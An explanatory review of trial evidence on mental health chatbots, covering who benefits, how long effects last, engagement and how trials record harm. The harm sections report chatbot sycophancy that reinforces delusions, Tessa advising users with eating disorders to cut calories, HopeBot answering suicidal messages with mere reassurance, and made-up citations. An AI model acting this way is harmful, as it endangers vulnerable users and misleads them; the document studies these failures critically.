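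In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT or to a group that only filled in questionnaires. Comparing ChatGPT with the questionnaire group tests whether a general assistant helps at all, and comparing it with the specialized chatbot tests whether the therapeutic design adds anything when both programs can converse freely.

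These are the right comparisons for the many people now choosing between a free assistant they already have and an app designed for therapy. But this was a pilot with about 60 people per group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. A larger trial would take longer, and the company might replace the model before the results came out. Researchers could partly solve this by keeping the protocol ready and repeating the trial with each major version, which would also show whether better models relieve more distress.

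## Who benefits and how long the effect lasts

The average effect of a chatbot is a poor guide to who should use one, because the trials enrolled very different people, from patients with a diagnosis to any student who volunteered. Sohn and colleagues grouped their depression trials by type of sample and found an average effect of 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in subclinical samples and 0.07 in nonclinical ones. These equal about 3.2, 1.7 and 0.4 points on a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5. The effect differed significantly by sample type (P = .001), but not by any other characteristic they tested.

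### Effects by starting severity

Two other reviews that made the same division disagree with each other:

| Review | Outcome | Clinical: g (95% interval) | Subclinical or symptomatic | Nonclinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | Depression | 0.64 (0.20 to 1.09) | 0.34 (0.13 to 0.55) | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |
| Review of 12- to 25-year-olds | Depression | 0.91 (−0.11 to 1.94) | 0.74 (0.50 to 0.98) | 0.04 (−0.38 to 0.46) |
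| He and colleagues | Depression | 0.20 (0.04 to 0.36) | 0.42 (0.20 to 0.63) | 0.42 (0.13 to 0.70) |
| | Generalized anxiety | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.27) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.40 (0.29 to 0.51) |

*Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* reports results similar to Sohn and colleagues', but only its subclinical figure, which comes from six trials, is reasonably precise. The nonclinical figure comes from two trials and the clinical figure from one, apparently the Woebot pilot with 17 teenagers. Lau and colleagues also found larger effects on depression in people with depression than in people with stress or other conditions.

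He and colleagues found no significant difference for depression (P = .21). For generalized anxiety, they found a significant difference in the opposite direction, with the largest effect in people who had not been recruited for symptoms (P = .005). Sohn and colleagues cite this review as finding no difference for anxiety, which understates the disagreement.

Part of the conflict comes from how the reviewers define "clinical". He and colleagues used the term only for patients of psychiatric hospitals and counted anyone else with a diagnosis or raised symptoms as symptomatic. Their clinical samples probably include many people in avatar therapy, in which a patient who hears hostile voices talks to a digital figure that imitates one of them. Avatar therapy accounts for 7 of their 27 depression comparisons and is very different from a CBT chatbot.

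Only two of Sohn and colleagues' ten trials with clinical samples, the Therabot trial and the Woebot pilot, recruited people for depression, and both also took people with other conditions. Five recruited people for a physical illness, such as diabetes, Parkinson's disease or irritable bowel syndrome. The other three recruited people with insomnia, people with panic disorder and people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Some of the patients with physical illnesses were also depressed, but the figure of 0.64 is not an estimate for severe depression. Sohn and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that chatbots help especially "in individuals with greater depressive severity".

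The difference of 0.30 between the clinical and subclinical samples could also be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 0.22. But the analysis shows fairly clearly that chatbots barely affect depression in people who were not recruited for any symptoms or illness. The upper limit of the confidence interval for that group is 0.15, below what researchers usually call a small effect.

### Why the effect is so small in people without symptoms

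The simplest explanation for the smaller effects in people with few symptoms is that they have little room to improve. If a chatbot reduces everyone's symptoms by 15%, people who would otherwise score 14 on the PHQ-9 improve by 2.1 points, and people who would otherwise score 5 improve by 0.75. With a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, the standardized effects are 0.42 and 0.15. The first is nearly three times as large, even though both groups' symptoms fell by the same percentage.

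If this is the explanation, the pattern doesn't mean that chatbots suit people with severe depression best. These people might respond less well than people with moderate symptoms, which would be consistent with He and colleagues' figure of 0.20 for psychiatric patients.

It also doesn't show whether chatbots could prevent depression. A trial could detect prevention only after a fair number of people in the control group had become depressed, which could take a year or more. Several of the nonclinical trials lasted less than two weeks.

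The clinical trials were also smaller. Based on the sample sizes that Sohn and colleagues list, they averaged about 90 people, compared with about 350 for the nonclinical trials of depression. Small trials in that review tended to find larger effects, so publication bias could create a difference between clinical and nonclinical samples even if chatbots worked equally well in both.

Some of the nonclinical trials also tested programs unlikely to do much for depression, including a single session with MYLO, a four-day program to build resilience, and a chatbot to prevent eating disorders. He and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.61 for programs aimed directly at it and 0.18 for the rest (P = .004), but Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind.

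To find out whether people with more symptoms really benefit more, researchers would have to compare them with people with milder symptoms in the same trial, using the same chatbot and control. A single trial is usually too small for this. Reviewers could collect participants' individual records from many trials and make the comparison within each trial, but these review teams all compared trial averages.

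### Regression to the mean

Sohn and colleagues suggest that the larger improvement in clinical samples may partly reflect regression to the mean. People with high depression scores when they join a trial are more likely than others to have just had an unusually bad two weeks, so their next score tends to be lower even without treatment.

The size of the fall depends on how strongly a person's scores at different times are correlated. Take an invented population with an average PHQ-9 of 6 and a correlation of 0.7 between two measurements. A trial that recruits people averaging 15 should expect their next score to be

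6 + 0.7 × (15 − 6) = 12.3

which is a fall of 2.7 points without any help. A trial that takes people at random starts at 6 and stays there. If the chatbot lowers scores by a further 1.5 points in both trials, the results are:

| | Recruited for high scores | Recruited at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the start | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| Control group at the end | 12.3 | 6.0 |
| Chatbot group at the end | 10.8 | 4.5 |
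| Fall in the chatbot group | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Difference between groups at the end | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Regression to the mean can't, by itself, explain why Sohn and colleagues found a larger effect in clinical samples. They calculated their effects from the difference between the chatbot and comparison groups' scores at the end of treatment. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of people having a bad spell, so regression lowers both averages equally and cancels out of that difference. Someone who looked only at the chatbot users, without a comparison group, would think the program worked almost three times as well for people with high scores.

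It can distort the result of a single small trial if the groups happen to differ at the start. Suppose the chatbot group in the example began at 16 and the control group at 14. If the chatbot had no effect, their scores would fall to 13.0 and 11.6. A comparison of changes would favor the chatbot by 0.6 points, while a comparison of final scores would favor the control group by 1.4. But such imbalances are equally likely in either direction, so they should largely average out across trials.

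Regression to the mean is a much bigger problem for evidence without a control group, such as a company's report that its users' scores fell by a third in a month.

### The trial in new and expectant mothers

The trial of a generative chatbot in new and expectant mothers, reported in November 2026, could have found no benefit even if the chatbot helped those who were depressed. If the trial enrolled women whether or not they were depressed, only about one in eight would have had depressive symptoms, based on the share Shroff gives. If the chatbot lowered those women's scores by 3 points and did nothing for the rest, the average benefit would be less than 0.4 points. A trial would need about 2,800 women per group to detect that reliably.

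Two earlier trials in Sohn and colleagues' review enrolled parents regardless of symptoms. One offered Woebot to 192 women who had recently given birth, and the other offered Parentbot to couples recruited at antenatal clinics in Singapore. Both belong to the review's nonclinical group, where the average effect was 0.07. Another null result in mothers not selected for symptoms would fit that pattern, but a null result in mothers who were already depressed would be serious evidence against the chatbot.

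### Who is missing from the trials

Most participants were women. In He and colleagues' review, they made up 75% of the participants whose sex was reported. In Sohn and colleagues' review, women were the majority in 25 of the 35 trials that gave a figure. One exception was a trial of veterans with chronic pain, in which 19% of participants were women.

Gong and colleagues found that the effect on anxiety was 0.014 standard deviations larger for each additional percentage point of women in a trial. By that estimate, a trial with 80% women would have an effect 0.42 standard deviations larger than one with 50%, a difference greater than the average effect on anxiety in their review. A relationship this strong probably reflects other differences between the trials, and it doesn't establish that women benefit more than men. The same analysis found no such relationship for depression.

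Participants were also young. Of the 36 trials in Sohn and colleagues' review that reported average age, 20 had an average below 30 and only one had an average above 60. That trial enrolled 20 people with Parkinson's disease. Lau and colleagues include a larger trial of older people, which compared MYLO with ELIZA in 112 participants with an average age of 69. Neither He and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues found that effects on depression varied significantly with average age, but they had so few older participants that they could easily have missed a difference.

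No trial in Sohn and colleagues' review recruited people in acute crisis, and some researchers deliberately exclude them. For example, one of the Deprexis trials in Lau and colleagues' review required a low score on a question about suicide. This precaution is sensible, but it means the average effect can't be applied to people in crisis, who may also turn to a chatbot at night when nobody else is available.

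The research covers almost no low-income countries. Malawi is the only one in Sohn and colleagues' review. Gong and colleagues include a newer trial from Jordan, a middle-income country, in which distressed young people used a chatbot with human guidance.

### How long the benefit lasts

Most trials had little or no follow-up after treatment ended. Of the 32 trials in He and colleagues' review, 17 had no follow-up, and only 8 followed people for nine weeks or more. In Gong and colleagues' review, 11 of 29 trials had any follow-up, and 4 of those reached three months. The review of 12- to 25-year-olds found too little follow-up data to calculate an average.

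The available results are mostly for depression:

| Review | Outcome | Time since treatment | Trials or comparisons | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Depression | Up to 8 weeks | 5 | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.61 |
| | | 9 to 16 weeks | 8 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| | | 17 weeks or more | 9 | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.16 |
| | Generalized anxiety | Any | 15 | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 |
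| Gong and colleagues | Depression | Under 3 months | 5 | 0.36 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| | | 3 months or more | 4 | 0.28 | −0.17 to 0.74 |
| | Anxiety | Any | 8 | 0.19 | −0.04 to 0.43 |
| Lau and colleagues | Depression | 6 to 12 months | – | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.40 |

He and colleagues write in their abstract that most long-term effects were not significant. Depression was an exception, with an average effect of 0.16 across all follow-ups (interval 0.06 to 0.26). But they counted any assessment after the end of treatment as long-term, and the benefit came entirely from the first 16 weeks, with practically none after that. General distress also improved at follow-up, by 0.39, but all of those assessments took place within eight weeks.

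Gong and colleagues found a significant average effect on depression across all nine follow-up trials, at 0.32 (interval 0.09 to 0.55). They conclude that the effect was not significant at follow-up, whether before or after three months. This is misleading, because splitting the trials into sets of five and four made each interval too wide to exclude zero. Their results support some benefit at follow-up but can't show how long it lasts.

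Lau and colleagues found the longest-lasting benefit, a small effect on depression that remained at 6 to 12 months. They found no significant effect on anxiety or stress at follow-up. Several of the trials they reviewed tested Deprexis, and in one that followed people for six months, both groups also had psychotherapy. The result is encouraging for structured programs like Deprexis, but it is weak evidence that two weeks with Woebot would still help six months later.

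In Gong and colleagues' review, the average effect on depression falls from 0.55 at the end of treatment (27 trials) to 0.32 at follow-up (9 trials). If those 9 trials had smaller effects to begin with, part of the apparent fading is due to the change in which trials are counted. A fair comparison would use the same trials at both times.

Even a real decline in the effect may occur without chatbot users relapsing. Suppose their average symptom score falls from 12 to 9 by the end of treatment and to 8 by follow-up, while the control group's falls from 12 to 10.5 and then to 8.5. The difference shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.5 because the controls caught up, but the chatbot would still have brought relief sooner.

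Waitlists make long follow-up difficult because researchers often give the waiting group the chatbot after the main assessment, which leaves no comparison group. Keeping people waiting longer would preserve the comparison but delay their help. Giving the control group information instead avoids this conflict, because participants already have something to use. Gong and colleagues recommend longer follow-up and trials of automated booster sessions, which might help people keep up the skills they learned.

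### Engagement and dose

The reviews contain surprisingly little evidence that using a chatbot more brings more improvement, though people can't benefit much from one they hardly open.

In the trials that reported these figures, Gong and colleagues found that users on average exchanged 494 messages with the chatbot and completed 7.6 modules. Reported time with the program ranged from 50 to 134 minutes, compared with more than six hours for Therabot. Each average comes from a different small group of trials, and only about one in ten trials reported the number of sessions. Gong and colleagues say heavier use is generally associated with better outcomes, but they cite other research for this and did not test it themselves.

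Longer programs had a larger effect on depression in one review and a smaller effect in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. In Gong and colleagues' review, the effect rose from 0.49 for programs of up to four weeks to 0.78 for those of nine weeks or more. In He and colleagues' review, it fell from 0.57 to 0.25.

He and colleagues found better support for a dose effect when they looked at minutes of use per day. Each extra minute was associated with an effect on depression 0.16 standard deviations larger (interval 0.01 to 0.31). At that rate, raising daily use from one minute to six would add 0.8 standard deviations, which is hard to believe because it is more than twice the average benefit of these programs. The analysis compares average use across trials, and trials where people chatted longer may also have had better programs or more motivated participants.

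Using the same method, He and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.19 for programs that sent automatic reminders and 0.43 for those that did not (P = .04). This gap is more likely to come from other differences between the programs than from the reminders themselves. If so, the result for minutes per day is open to the same doubt.

Huang and colleagues found no stable relationship between improvement in depression and adherence, which they defined as the share of participants who completed the trial protocol. They also calculated adherence for control groups, including people who had no chatbot, so it measures staying in the trial more than using the program.

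They also rated how frequent the interaction was in each trial from 1 to 5, based on the published descriptions. The effect was 0.92 in trials with high ratings and 0.26 in those with low ratings, but the interval for the high-rated trials included zero (−0.11 to 1.95). The XiaoNan trial had a low rating but an effect of 0.94 in the chatbot's favor, which is evidence against a link between frequent interaction and benefit. They coded improvement as a negative number, then described this result as a "significant negative effect" and suggested that too little interaction may have limited the benefit.

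Even data on individual users would not show whether using a chatbot more brings more benefit, because people choose how much to use it. Suppose a trial tests an ineffective chatbot on 100 people. Half are recovering anyway and have the energy to use it on 20 days, and their depression scores fall by 5 points. The other half stay depressed, stop after five days and improve by 1 point. Heavy users then improve by 4 points more than light users, although the chatbot helped nobody. The control group has the same mix of people and also improves by 3 points on average, so the randomized comparison correctly shows no effect.

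The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because people may stop using a chatbot once they feel better. Heavy use would then be associated with poor results even if the chatbot works. A correlation between use and improvement therefore doesn't establish whether a chatbot helps, does nothing or does harm.

To measure the effect of dose, researchers would need to assign it at random. They could give one group two weeks of access and another eight, or send daily prompts to half the users and none to the rest. They would then compare the groups, including everyone assigned to them regardless of how much each person used the program. If the prompts increased use but not improvement, developers would have good reason to stop treating time in the app as a measure of success.

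## What the trials record about harm

A chatbot can lower the average depression score and still make some of its users worse. In a hypothetical trial, 80 of 100 chatbot users improve by 4 points on the PHQ-9 and 20 get worse by 5, while in a control group of 100, 90 improve by 1 point and 10 get worse by 5. The chatbot group does 1.8 points better on average, slightly more than the usual benefit in these trials, but twice as many of its members get worse. In a meta-analysis of average scores, this trial would still count in the chatbot's favor.

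If a chatbot helped everyone equally, fewer chatbot users than controls should get worse. Suppose the controls improve by 1.5 points on average and the chatbot users by 3, with a standard deviation of 5 points in both groups. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 10% of controls and under 6% of chatbot users would get worse by 5 points or more. If the same share of each group got worse even though chatbot users improved more on average, that would suggest the chatbot helps some people and harms others. Reviewers could check this if trials published how many people in each group got worse.

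### What counts as an adverse event

Clinical trials usually record harm as adverse events. *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* gives the standard definition as an "untoward medical occurrence". A serious adverse event leads to an outcome such as hospitalization, death or disability, or would have done so without intervention.

This definition suits drugs better than conversations. For mental health treatment, the same paper also counts worsening symptoms, new symptoms and a failure to improve as harms. Failure to improve can be a harm because an ineffective treatment can keep someone from getting an effective one. Between 3% and 10% of psychotherapy patients deteriorate during treatment, and researchers disagree about whether some worsening is a necessary part of therapy.

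*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* includes a trial of an online program for people distressed about their appearance. Mild adverse events, mainly anxiety and low well-being, affected 32% of the program's users and 13% of people who received supportive therapy. Two users said anxiety from the exposure exercises had worsened their sleep. The problems passed within three months for all but four of the program's users. Counting these events without considering how long they lasted would make the program look more dangerous than it was.

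The same review lists two trials with no adverse events in either group. Among people in distress, someone nearly always gets worse over several weeks, with or without treatment. It is therefore more likely that the trials defined adverse events narrowly, or that researchers didn't ask about them, than that nobody got worse.

### Rare events and the rule of three

Even careful researchers will usually miss a rare event in a small trial. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that none of n users experiences it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

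(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of 200 users has a serious event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, a health service that offered the chatbot to 10,000 people would see 150 serious events. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take 3,000 users without a serious event.

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, point out that nobody outside the company has verified this figure. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. But if a chatbot caused a crisis in 0.15% of its users, a trial with 100 users would probably contain no such case.

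The rule of three also understates the difficulty of detecting harm, because serious events happen in control groups too. If 1% of controls and 2% of chatbot users had one, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No trial in the review by Sohn and colleagues was that large. Pooling trials could help, as it does for average benefits, but only if they recorded the same events in the same way.

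### What the trials counted

Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 trials they reviewed gave no data on adverse events or systematic safety monitoring. This gap is separate from the risk-of-bias ratings.

The trials that did address safety recorded different things. In the Woebot pilot with 17 teenagers, the researchers had procedures for detecting suicide risk. In a trial of a Woebot version for substance misuse, with 180 adults, they reported no serious adverse events related to taking part. If half of those adults used Woebot, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.3% for the rate of such events among users. The Therabot researchers counted how often staff stepped in, which is closer to a record of near misses than of harm.

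Trials of digital treatments in general have a similar gap. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) examined trials in a public registry. According to *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, 69% of the 23 trials had published some statement about identifying adverse events, but only 26% reported the number of events in their main findings, and only 17% examined whether the events were related to the program.

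Generative chatbots need closer monitoring because nobody has read their replies in advance. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health. Only two studies had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was. The two were the Therabot trial and a trial by Campellone and colleagues comparing generative and rule-based versions of a Woebot program. The Woebot trial recorded four instances of undesired behavior, including a message about being hungover, and no serious harm. Because only about 80 people used the generative version, that result is compatible with a true rate of serious harm of up to nearly 4%.

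The studies also excluded many of the people most at risk. Five of the 21 excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and the Therabot trial also excluded people with mania or psychosis. These are sensible precautions, but a public app has no researcher screening its users, so they will include people the trials would have excluded.

In others of the 21 studies, problems came to light without formal monitoring. HopeBot, a chatbot that screens people for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. Another chatbot cited articles that did not exist. Olisaeloka and colleagues think other failures probably went undetected, because in most of the studies nobody monitored the conversations. They found the most visible failures in programs that relied mainly on written instructions to the model, and the most credible safety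 records in programs that combined several safeguards. In Woebot's generative version, for example, one filter screened each message from the user and others checked the reply before the user saw it.

A companion paper on the same 21 studies, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, covers the chatbots' design and users' opinions of them. Satisfaction was moderate to high, but use often declined over time, partly because inaccurate or unsuitable replies reduced users' trust. High satisfaction is weak evidence of safety because users may like a reply that a clinician would consider dangerous.

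Counts of safety alerts are also hard to interpret. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required them to contact the person. These counts leave out any people in trouble whom the system missed, and finding them would require someone to read conversations that triggered no alert.

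### What researchers know about harm from language models

Diel and colleagues cast a much wider net, including general assistants and companion apps as well as programs built for treatment. They found 119 articles on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health. Few of these articles measured harm to users directly:

| Subject | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Argument and commentary only |
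| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tested replies to invented or standard messages |
| Relying on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Mixed, including 3 experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlated use and symptoms at one point in time |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | 6 were conceptual |

The review lists 22 types of harm, all taken from the 32 conceptual articles. The articles most often mentioned poor protection of private data (13 articles), false information (12) and bias (12). Nine mentioned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, which could reinforce a delusion or a plan for self-harm. These counts show how many articles mention a harm, not how common or severe it is, and Diel and colleagues say that the rates remain unclear.

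Tests with invented messages provide firmer evidence that unsafe replies can occur. In one such test, chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, and did so more readily when the user only hinted at the delusion. But these tests can't show whether a real person would act on an unsafe reply or ignore it. They also usually start a new conversation, whereas a real user may have weeks of chat history, and replies can get worse as a conversation goes on.

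Diel and colleagues excluded articles about benefits, so their review can't show whether these chatbots do more harm than good. They also did not appraise the quality of the studies. Newspaper reports and lawsuits describe much more serious harm, including suicides, but they can't establish how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it. Chung (2026) argues that formal safety monitoring is needed to find out whether such reports reflect a real clinical risk.

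### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after its trial

A trial's safety findings apply only to the version of the chatbot that researchers tested. Tessa was a scripted chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. Its trial, one of the 39 in the review by Sohn and colleagues, enrolled 700 women in the United States who were at high risk of developing an eating disorder and were 21 years old on average. The trial ran for six months and was one of the larger and longer tests of a mental health chatbot.

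The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, later offered the chatbot to people looking for help. It had to withdraw the chatbot after it began recommending, for example, that users eat fewer calories, according to *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse.

By then the company running the software had added features that generated new answers. The women in the trial had used the scripted version, so even a perfect safety record among them would not have shown what the altered program might tell someone. The mistake was to apply the trial's results to a changed program because it was still called "Tessa".

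A service can guard against this by recording which version researchers tested and repeating the safety checks whenever the developer changes the model, the instructions or the filters. A full trial for every update would be impractical, but a set of test conversations about food, weight and self-harm would be easy to repeat. In a program for people with eating disorders, an obvious check is whether the chatbot advises users to cut calories.

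### Loneliness and emotional dependence

Dependence is harder to test for in advance because it develops over weeks. In the best-known experiment, a four-week study from 2025, researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot in different ways, such as by text or by voice, and for personal or impersonal conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

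According to Diel and colleagues, the conditions that the study randomly assigned had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes and were more dependent on it. This second result is a correlation, so heavier use may not have caused the worse outcomes. Loneliness, for example, may lead people to talk to a chatbot more.

Everyone in the randomized study used a chatbot, so it compared kinds of use and doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. To find out whether chatbot use makes people lonelier, researchers would need a comparison group that didn't use chatbots, and they would have to keep its members from using the ones already on their phones.

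A study of 3,843 adolescents at two points in time found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on a chatbot, but dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. This gives some support to the idea that distress comes before dependence. It is better evidence than a single survey, but an unmeasured factor, such as trouble at home, could still have caused both.

The questionnaires used to measure dependence are also weak. One survey of 1,000 users classified 76% as lightly to moderately dependent, a share so high that the questionnaire may be counting ordinary frequent use as dependence. Many of these questionnaires borrow items from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and Diel and colleagues found none that had been properly validated for emotional attachment to a chatbot.

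Interviews show more clearly what dependence can involve. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion in another app. A trial that stops measuring on the last day of access would miss this kind of harm. Interviews can't show how common it is, but therapeutic chatbots can shut down too, as Woebot did.

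### The risk of leaving distress untreated

Defenders of chatbots can reply that leaving people untreated is also dangerous. Depression can get worse, and some people will harm themselves while they wait for help. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite estimates that up to 85% of people with mental disorders receive no care, especially in low- and middle-income countries. If a chatbot prevents more crises than it causes, withholding it until its safety is certain would do harm.

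Users mostly report good experiences. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, most people ranked constant availability and accessibility as their top reasons for using a chatbot, and negative experiences were uncommon in both a student sample and a general one. This makes frequent, obvious harm less likely. But people who have had a crisis or given up on chatbots may be less likely to answer such a survey, and users may not notice that a chatbot has kept them from seeing a doctor.

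The reply is sound, but it compares two rates, and most trials report neither. *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* shows how researchers could compare them, although the app it tested is not a chatbot. The trial recorded harm in both groups. After eight weeks, 7.9% of app users had deteriorated on the PHQ-9 by more than the smallest change that matters to patients, compared with 13% of controls (P = .05). At the later follow-up, the rates were 9% and 10.1%, and 22.7% of app users and 24.4% of controls reported suicidal thoughts. On these measures, app users did no worse than controls and may have been somewhat safer during the first eight weeks.

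The follow-up figures depend heavily on who answered. Only 211 of the 523 app users completed the follow-up questionnaire, compared with 307 of the 522 controls. If the missing app users had deteriorated at twice the rate of those who answered, the rate among all app users would be about 14%. If the missing controls resembled the controls who answered, the control rate would stay at 10%, and the app would then look harmful. For a fair comparison, researchers need to trace the people who didn't answer, for instance through health records.

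Even with good data, someone would have to judge whether a chatbot's benefits justify its harms. Suppose a chatbot prevented 500 cases of worsening depression among 10,000 users but caused ten additional suicide attempts. Neither the average effect nor the total number of events can settle whether that is acceptable. The people running a service would want to know who the ten were and whether they could have been recognized beforehand and offered something else.

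### What an adequate trial should record

Trials of other online treatments already plan how to monitor harm. The protocol *A pragmatic randomized control trial and realist evaluation* lists adverse events in advance, including psychiatric hospitalization, emergency visits, use of crisis services, death and a rise in score on the PHQ-9's ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. An independent board reviews the data after 150 people have completed three months and again after 500. In *Internet-based transdiagnostic treatment for emotional disorders in Arabic- and Farsi-speaking refugees*, participants also complete a questionnaire about the treatment's negative effects and can describe others in their own words.

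A chatbot trial should add harms specific to conversation with a program. At a minimum, it should record the following, in both groups wherever possible:

| Harm | What to record | What a simpler measure would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | The share of people whose symptoms worsen by an amount fixed in advance | People who got worse while the average improved |
| Suicidal thoughts | Answers to the ninth PHQ-9 question, reported separately, plus self-harm and emergency care | A rise in suicidal thoughts while the total score falls |
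| Dependence | Distress when access ends, loss of contact with other people, failed attempts to cut down | The difference between a useful habit and a harmful one |
| Delayed help-seeking | Whether and when people contact a doctor, therapist or crisis service | People who stay with the chatbot when they need more |
| Unsafe replies | Clinicians' ratings of a random sample of conversations, including long ones, and what the user did next | Failures that triggered no alert |

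A chatbot might delay someone from seeing a doctor or encourage them to go sooner. Comparing when people in each trial group first contacted a doctor would show which happens more often. Asking people whether they intend to seek help is easier, but many people who intend to call a doctor don't.

Monitoring may prevent the harm a trial is meant to count, because researchers who see that a participant is suicidal have to act. The results then apply to a supervised chatbot, as in the Therabot trial. Researchers should therefore publish every intervention and the reason for it, so that people running a service without monitoring staff can see how often they would have needed them.

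Trials will still be too small to detect the rarest harmful events, so developers and health services would have to keep counting them after release, using the same definitions as the trials and recording which version of the chatbot each person used. As of November 2026, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO).
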